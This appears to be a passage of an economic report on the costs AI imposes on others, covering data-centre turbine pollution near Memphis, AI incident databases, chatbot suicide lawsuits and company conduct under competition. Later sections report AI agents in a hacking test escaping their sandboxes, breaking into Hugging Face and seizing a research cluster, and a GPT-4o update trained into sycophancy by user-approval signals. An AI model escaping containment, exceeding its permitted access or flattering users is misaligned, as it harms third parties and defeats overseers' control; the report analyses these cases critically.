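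Grid upgrades are a separate charge. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that utilities in seven PJM states passed on $4.3bn of costs for connecting data centres in 2024 to all their customers. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission concluded in 2024 that data centres there had so far paid their full share. The commission also warned that growth in data centres could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

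Data centres can lower bills if the grid has room for them, because they share the fixed cost of existing lines. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew. PJM's experience suggests that this benefit disappears once spare capacity runs out.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

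xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, built its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the grid could supply them. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organisation filed in federal court, describes how the company began. It had 16 gas turbines running at its first site, Colossus 1, by August 2024, and 35 on site by the following March, all without air permits. It later obtained a permit for a different set of turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles.

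The second data centre, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines there needed no permit, because each would stay on a trailer and leave within 12 months. The plaintiffs replied that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

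In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines, all with selective catalytic reduction, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Construction ran late, and xAI kept adding temporary turbines instead. By August there were 69, according to state records cited in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026). Only 14 of them had the control system.

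Nobody was continuously measuring what came out of the temporary turbines. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that had recently been active was 25 km away, and by May it had reported no data for 2026. Qiang and colleagues therefore used satellite data to compare the air within 5 km of the plant with the air in similar areas 10–20 km away, and then compared that difference with the difference on the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the plant rose by about 49%, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the United States. Two older power plants nearby could not have caused it, since they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

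About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increases. Two thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76% are Black, and 27% are below the poverty line.

The two research teams disagree about how much the plant emits.

| | Qiang and colleagues | Gauld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides per hour | 216 kg | 870 kg |
| Period in 2026 | April to July | March to mid-August |
| Main method | Turbine records and typical emission rates | Satellite images of the plume |
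| Compared with the permit for 41 permanent turbines | About 5 times | About 19 times |

The slight difference in periods cannot account for a fourfold gap. Gauld and colleagues tested their method on seven power plants with known emissions, found that its readings were too low, and multiplied their results by 1.78. Even without that correction, their figure would be more than twice the other team's. Gas deliveries to the site imply between 181 and 309 kg an hour later in the summer, which supports Qiang and colleagues' estimate. Continuous monitors on the turbines, which the permit for the permanent plant requires, would have settled the question.

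On the lower figure, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the pollution causes 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49m. If the higher figure is right, the toll would be roughly four times as large. Neither estimate includes asthma in children or deaths from smog. The climate damage is probably greater. The lower inventory implies the plant produces about 590 megawatts on average, and at 0.55 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, its emissions do about $540m of damage a year.

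Mississippi's government had little reason to prevent these deaths, because 82% of them occur in other states. On new turbines, the control system would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years. If Mississippi counted only its own residents, the benefit would be less than a third of the cost. The benefit is also less than the cost if it is counted only during a turbine's temporary stay at one site, even though the turbine may later pollute another. A state regulator, like a company, can therefore ignore harm that falls mostly on outsiders.

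### What the courts have done

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private groups enforce pollution rules. In May it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued. In June the US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, supported by a declaration from the Pentagon. The judge refused on 19 October. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that the department had also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the lawsuit.

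On 30 October the judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt "mobile sources" and let the case proceed. She accepted that the state had told xAI it needed no permit, but held that this did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The plaintiffs had less success against the permanent plant, because in November a state board upheld the permit for the plant's 41 turbines after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

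The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At the maximum, the penalty for one violation lasting a year would be $45m, close to the lower estimate of the harm to health. But if a data centre costs $40bn and its owner pays 10% a year to finance it, each day it stands idle costs $11m, nearly 90 times the maximum daily penalty for one violation. A company in a hurry might therefore run its turbines without a permit even if it were certain to pay the penalty, so an order to switch them off would be a stronger threat.

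This lawsuit depends on an existing pollution rule, though not one specific to AI. Southaven residents have also brought a more traditional class action. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) says they complain of lost sleep and lower property values because of the noise. People can bring this kind of suit even in an unregulated market, and it works better for noise than for fumes because neighbours can tell where noise comes from.

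### Market responses

Electricity is expensive, so companies have a reason to save it even without regulation. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the computing done in the world's data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Google said in 2025 that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year.

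But efficiency has not held total use down recently. American data centres used more than twice as much electricity in 2023 as in 2018. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point to the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient. Companies also save too little power when its price leaves out the damage it causes. In the 100-megawatt example, cutting electricity use by a tenth saves the company $6m a year but is worth almost $13m to society.

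Some companies build their own power plants, mainly to avoid waiting for the grid. When a company pays for its own plant, it spares other customers the cost of new lines, but the data centre's neighbours may breathe more pollution. Qiang and colleagues report that the planned capacity of gas plants that would supply American data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Nearly half of the proposed equipment would emit more per unit of electricity than a modern combined-cycle plant.

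Companies have also made promises about electricity bills. In early 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and Anthropic said it would pay for grid upgrades and offset price increases that its data centres caused. Both promises are voluntary and came when voters were already angry about electricity prices. Utility regulators can check whether companies keep such promises more easily than chatbot customers can.

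### Tariffs and ballots

Special tariffs turn similar promises into rules. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. Large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If a project fails, its owner therefore bears more of the cost of the lines that the utility built for it. Requests for connections then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative. Local power lines are already a monopoly with regulated prices, so such a tariff changes an existing rule rather than restricting a free market. It does not address carbon emissions or air pollution.

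On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, most of which would restrict construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which uses a count by CNBC, reports that voters sided against the industry almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These measures are rules, but they also give residents something to bargain with. If a town can refuse a data centre, the developer has to win its consent, perhaps by offering quieter turbines or a payment towards the schools. This is close to the bargaining that Coase described, with a vote in place of thousands of private deals. It works for harms that stay inside the town, but people in Memphis can't vote in Southaven, and a data centre that one county rejects may go to another with a dirtier grid, where it will do more damage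 to the climate.

### Whether AI cuts emissions elsewhere

AI may prevent more emissions than it causes. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency put emissions from the electricity data centres use at 180 million tonnes a year and expected them to reach 300 to 500 million by 2035. It calculated that widely adopting existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. In *Green and intelligent*, Stern and colleagues (2025) estimate savings of 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, food and road transport.

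Both describe what could happen, and the agency warned that nothing currently ensures such wide adoption. O'Neill and colleagues note that more than 80% of studies portray AI's effect on the environment as positive, but that most look at particular uses and neglect economy-wide effects, such as people consuming more when goods become cheaper. Their own view that growth would outweigh the savings is also a prediction.

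Some direct evidence supports particular uses of AI. In 2023 Google and American Airlines tested AI forecasts that helped pilots avoid air where aircraft form contrails, the streaks of cloud that trap heat. The 70 test flights produced 54% less contrail than comparable flights. Many such tools need far less computing than a large chatbot, so their benefits are a weak argument for building the largest data centres.

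AI's climate benefits elsewhere don't make it efficient to leave data centres' pollution unpriced, since a data centre running on clean power could produce the same benefits. The market also undersupplies those benefits. An airline that avoids contrails burns slightly more fuel and earns nothing for the warming it prevents, so it has little reason to pay for forecasts of where contrails will form.

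## How often harm comes back to the company: incident records and lawsuits

No company publishes its returned share, the fraction of a harm that comes back to it as a cost. Researchers have to estimate it from AI incident databases, which cover thousands of cases in little detail, and from lawsuits, which cover a few cases in depth.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must warn investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a kind of harm that regularly costs companies money should appear in their filings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested this using 9,001 incidents from three databases. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the warnings in company filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had warned of that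 type of risk beforehand or did so in its next filing.

In half of these incidents, the company did neither. The results varied greatly with the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Incidents whose type of risk the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 67% |
| Discrimination, loss of privacy, toxic content, unsafe use and harm to workers | 36–45%, depending on the type |
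| Damage to public information, democracy or the balance of power | 2% |

Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference depends on whether anyone can hold the company to account. A person who suffers discrimination can complain, sue or stop using the product, but damage to public information affects everyone a little and rarely gives anyone a claim. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second. Companies disclosed none of the 65 incidents that damaged public information, which fits the expectation that they bear almost none of the harm from lost shared knowledge.

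Fraud also fits this explanation. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of fraud cases, many of which involved criminals using an AI system or a platform to cheat other people. Victims of a fake advertisement on Facebook lose money, but the law largely protects Facebook from having to repay them.

Companies now disclose more of their risks in advance. The share of incidents involving a type of risk they had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for damage to public information, democracy and the balance of power, that share has been 96% since 2024. The gap also exists within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned about 66% of its system failures but none of its harms to society.

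The ranking of harms is more informative than the percentages, because filings don't show what a company paid. If Alphabet fully compensated the victims of a $10m harm, 100% of the harm would have come back to it, but investors in a company with revenue of more than $350bn a year would hardly notice. A company may also warn of a risk that has never cost it anything, to protect itself from shareholder lawsuits. The study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

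### How often somebody pays

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked at what followed 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024. Victims received compensation in 6.13% of them, and someone faced a fine, a prosecution or another penalty in 10.75%.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
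| Lawsuit | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
| Penalty or other repercussion | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design | 10.6% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| End of a product or feature | 4.4% |

Government bodies imposed the penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents that led to penalties. They often enforced general laws, such as privacy laws, rather than AI-specific rules. Private lawsuits produced concrete results much less often than regulators' cases, although many of those lawsuits were still pending when the study ended.

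The returned share may be very different from 6.13%, because some incidents do much more harm than others. If 100 incidents each do $1m of harm and companies pay in full for six of them, the returned share is 6%. But if those six did $50m of harm each, companies would pay $300m of a total of $394m, or 76%. Real payments vary even more. A court in Milan ordered Google to pay €3,800 for damaging a businessman's reputation, while the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5bn over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The study also doesn't record lost sales, which could cost a company more than damages do.

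An AI model did most of the sorting and agreed with human coders about the responses 87% of the time, so small percentages, such as the one for compensation, could be quite far off.

### What the databases miss

Both studies depend on incidents that reached the news. Suppose AI products harm people 10,000 times, journalists report 100 of those cases, and companies compensate the victims in six of the reported cases. A database built from news reports would show compensation in 6% of cases. If no other victims received anything, the true rate would be 0.06%.

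The databases can also understate how often companies pay, because a company that quickly refunds a customer seldom makes the news. Such refunds may be common for small losses. For serious harms, the databases probably overstate how often companies pay, because publicity puts pressure on companies and helps victims find lawyers. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases overrepresent incidents at large companies in English-speaking countries.

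News reports often appear before anyone knows how a case will end. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used one article for each of 9,705 database entries to classify how companies and others responded. They warn that a reported response may be only a promise, and they did not check whether anyone kept it. A lawsuit produces records over a longer period, and the best-documented lawsuits concern people who died after long conversations with chatbots.

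### The first suit against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to hook children, with humanlike mannerisms, long conversations and "heightened" sycophancy. By her account, the same features that kept users on the app harmed her son.

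Her case depended partly on whether a chatbot is a product. American law can hold the seller of a defective product strictly liable, but a service provider is usually liable only for negligence. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The ruling let the main product liability and wrongful death claims go ahead, according to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

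Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words, but Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Courts had earlier dismissed suits that blamed a song or a game for a suicide, partly to protect free speech. If every distressing conversation could lead to a lawsuit, companies might make chatbots refuse to talk to anyone who was sad, including people a conversation would help. A court can order a company to check ages without judging what a chatbot may say, but it is harder to restrict sycophancy that way because sycophancy is a design choice expressed entirely in words.

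No higher court reviewed the ruling, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including Garcia's. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies disclosed no terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Confidential settlements increase the share of harm that comes back to the company, but other companies and insurers cannot see by how much.

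### What a bankrupt company can pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Judging by its accounts, the company would probably have struggled even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes its figures from 404 Media, says that revenue never exceeded $5.3m a month. Computing alone cost an average of $7m a month from January to August 2026, and in August the company was losing $8–9m a month.

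The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that the courts drive dangerous products out of the market, and the product has not gone away. In December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had bid more than $32m for the platform and would keep it running. Disney would pay $20m for a licence to some of the company's technology and other rights. Both sales needed a court's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

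*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the court approved, says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Families with claims over past harm would then generally have to seek a share of the sale money instead of suing the new owner. The $32m bid includes $24.7m in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's payment brings that cash to about $45m. If the company kept losing money at its August rate until the end of December, when it expects to complete the sales, it would use up more than $20m of that.

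A bankrupt company first pays lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose $15m is left for everyone else, and their claims total $150m. Each would get ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5m claim would receive $500,000. This shortfall is an example of the judgment-proof problem. Families who also have a claim against Google are better off, because Google can pay.

A settlement may not fully protect a family if the company goes bankrupt. On 31 July, ten weeks before Character.AI's bankruptcy, MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that families in Colorado had signed agreements and were waiting for judges to approve them. If Character.AI still owed them money in October, they may have to join the other creditors. Bankruptcy can also limit governments' claims. After the genetic-testing company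 23andMe went bankrupt, a court told California to drop its claims for money against the company, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026).

The people who built the app were paid before Setzer's mother sued. In August 2024, after his death, Google hired Character.AI's founders and reportedly paid $2.7bn in a deal that bought out the company's investors. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes a later complaint, which alleges that the app's makers "walked away a billion dollars richer". Even a large judgment against the company could not have recovered that money from its former investors unless a court held them personally responsible.

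The new owner will be liable for harm it causes after the sale, but it may have few assets to lose. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a company that a venture fund set up in November 2026 to make the purchase. The attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, DC, had asked for nine conditions to protect users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of them were in the draft contract Character.AI gave to bidders. Character.AI says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

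### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They say OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If they are right, OpenAI may have made that choice partly because copyright violations were more likely to lead to lawsuits. Authors and newspapers had been suing the company since 2023, but no bereaved family had sued it before the Raines.

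In early 2026 a judge in San Francisco combined the Raines' suit with similar ones. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 cases, in which plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge put the cases on hold until a trial judge could take over. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

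Some plaintiffs represent people who may never have used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the resulting suits (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). If families like this one win, companies will have to pay for some externalities as well as for harm to their customers.

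More suits followed in the autumn. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, filed three in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT drew up a plan for a woman with epilepsy to reduce the medicine keeping her alive.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

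OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its reply to the suit, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent.

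An earlier risk of suicide makes the family's case harder to prove, but they do not have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be vulnerable. The 100 warnings can also count against OpenAI, since they suggest that the system detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. However, courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide.

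OpenAI makes a different argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is stronger when a user hides his intentions, so the outcome may depend on the chat logs.

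Lawsuits can address only the deaths that chat logs connect to a chatbot. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 14,000 of a chatbot's 100 million American users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 140 more deaths a year, and in most cases nobody could tell which ones. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about 140 deaths a year, but the company would earn nothing for preventing them. The number of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence of whether chatbots do more harm than good to people in distress.

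### How soon safeguards followed

Both companies added safeguards after the families of Setzer and Raine sued. The table shows the time from each death and each lawsuit to the safeguards. The safeguard dates come from the companies' own announcements.

| Safeguard | Time after the death | Time after the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: link to a suicide hotline and changes to its models for minors | 8 months | Same day |
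| Character.AI: separate model for teenagers | 9 months | 7 weeks |
| Character.AI: end of open-ended chat for under-18s | 21 months | 13 months |
| OpenAI: parental controls | 5½ months | 5 weeks |
| OpenAI: software that estimates users' ages | 9 months | 5 months |

Character.AI announced its first changes on the day that Garcia sued, and OpenAI published a list of planned improvements on the day that the Raines did. Neither company can have designed its changes that same day, so some of the work must have started earlier, but the lawsuits, or the publicity around them, probably affected at least the timing.

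Damages alone are unlikely to have prompted OpenAI to act. If each of the 12 combined cases ended in a $20m award, the total would be $240m, less than 2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13bn. The company had more reason to fear bad publicity, new laws and thousands of further suits like those against social media companies.

Character.AI took its strictest measure partly because of regulation. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop minors from chatting freely with its characters, and it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. California had passed a law on companion chatbots about two weeks earlier, and the day before the announcement, US senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The California law required precautions for suicidal users and for children but not a ban, so the company went further than it had to. But we can't infer from this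 what it would have done in an unregulated market, because AI-specific rules were already coming.

A lawsuit against one company is supposed to make others careful too. Garcia's suit was public in October 2024, but OpenAI introduced parental controls 11 months later, after a family had sued OpenAI itself. It may have thought that a general assistant was safer for teenagers than an app full of romantic characters. Confidential settlements also give other companies little idea of what the same mistake would cost them.

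## How leading AI companies have behaved under competition

Character.AI and OpenAI added safeguards after bereaved families sued them. But companies make most safety decisions before anyone sues, when they choose what to release, how to make money from it and how closely to watch their own tests. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how OpenAI and Anthropic made such choices.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

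In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring the answers they write and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

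A small increase in the weight given to user approval might be enough to train a model to flatter. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 0.90 on the main training signal and a flattering one scores 0.80, while 60% of users approve of the honest answer and 90% approve of the flattering one. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.82. If approval makes up 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.83 to 0.81, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody at the company asked for it.

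The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results despite the testers' concerns and launched the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

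OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, though no court or regulator had told it to. It also promised to block future launches over problems like sycophancy, even when user trials went well.

Competition for users made their approval valuable, and OpenAI could measure approval far more easily than harm. OpenAI withdrew the update because people noticed the flattery and complained publicly. A model only slightly more flattering than the previous one might have passed the same tests without causing any complaints.

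When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

OpenAI had already withdrawn the April version of GPT-4o, so that was not what the protesters lost, and some of them preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it. Their protests are therefore weak evidence that people want flattery. They do suggest that taking away a model people have become attached to hurts a company, even if it has good reasons.

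### Advertising in chatbots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on American adults using the free version or Go, a cheap subscription (OpenAI, 2026). More expensive plans have no adverts.

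In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot influence answers and that adverts will be labelled and separate from the answers. The company chooses adverts using the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, among other things. Users can avoid adverts by paying for a better plan or accepting fewer free messages.

OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that adverts were bringing in $1bn a year less than 200 days after launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the figure was $2bn before the Christmas shopping season and $3bn after a spike on Cyber Monday. These figures are recent sales scaled up to a full year, so the $3bn figure may not hold.

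Even $3bn a year from adverts is only about $3 for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, while a subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. OpenAI therefore has plenty of room to show more adverts. It also has a reason to, since The Business Index says it is considering selling shares to the public in 2027.

OpenAI's rivals have made different choices about advertising. Snyder writes in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that OpenAI's biggest competitors presented themselves as free of adverts and ran Super Bowl commercials attacking adverts in chatbots. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep adverts out of Claude. Google said in January that it had no plans for them in its Gemini app, though it sells adverts alongside AI answers in its search engine. Microsoft has put adverts in its chatbot since 2023. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant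 to choose which adverts to show them on Facebook and Instagram.

Anthropic's promise not to show adverts probably costs it little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn. An advertising business as large as OpenAI's would add $750m a quarter, less than 5% of that revenue, and Anthropic has far fewer users. Refusing adverts can also win it customers who dislike them. Here competition gives people a choice, and a company can profit from offering the more cautious option.

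OpenAI's promises address the most obvious danger of advertising, that a chatbot would recommend a hotel because the hotel had paid. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue, and whether ChatGPT can reliably recognise the "sensitive topics" near which OpenAI has promised not to advertise.

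Even if OpenAI keeps every promise, adverts can make it profitable to keep free users talking, as it already is for companion apps. Suppose answering a message costs 0.3 cents and an advert brings in 2 cents. Without adverts, OpenAI loses 0.3 cents on each extra message from a free user. With an advert on every fifth message, it brings in an average of 0.4 cents per message, for a profit of 0.1 cents.

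Users can see adverts and leave if there are too many, but they would find it much harder to detect a small bias in the answers or a model that had learned to prolong conversations. OpenAI could face claims under general laws against deceiving consumers if it secretly let advertisers influence answers, or broke its January 2026 promise not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it, but someone would first have to discover that it had done so.

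### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped from their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and admits that the company missed earlier signs. One team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed.

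OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

ChatGPT's customers had more protection. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. It had left some safeguards off in July to measure what the models could do. That is a reasonable explanation for removing safeguards that restrict a model, but not for the missing monitor, which can raise an alarm without restricting the model. Customers can refuse to buy an unsafe product, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

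Afterwards OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release, moved staff to safety work, and required monitoring for similar tests. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company can therefore slow down on its own, at least for a while, but OpenAI was also protecting itself, because the agents had taken control of one of its research clusters.

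There is little sign that customers punished OpenAI for the break-in. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others, partly because OpenAI's new model, Astra, impressed people. The break-in did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers, so they had little selfish reason to leave.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, though people had previously thought it was one or two. About 1,200 agents had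 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR wants independent investigations of serious incidents to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of agents violating their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies. In an unregulated market, a company can refuse an investigation, and one that agrees may look worse than rivals that keep their incidents secret.

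In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

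Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge who is right. Companies need to keep some secrets, especially from rivals. But whatever the real reason for these dismissals, if employees come to think they could be fired for speaking frankly to an investigator, future investigators will learn less.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for someone who endangers the community. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused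 to give details.

The state is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $2.5bn. The order to change its practices could matter more than either sum. The claims rest on general laws that could operate in an unregulated market, but bringing them took a state with subpoena power.

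OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. If so, other companies have reason to take precautions too. But Boone reports that the state's complaint also cites problems OpenAI itself disclosed, so other companies may decide it is safer to disclose less. Requiring every company to report incidents would remove that advantage.

### Structures meant to limit the pull of profit

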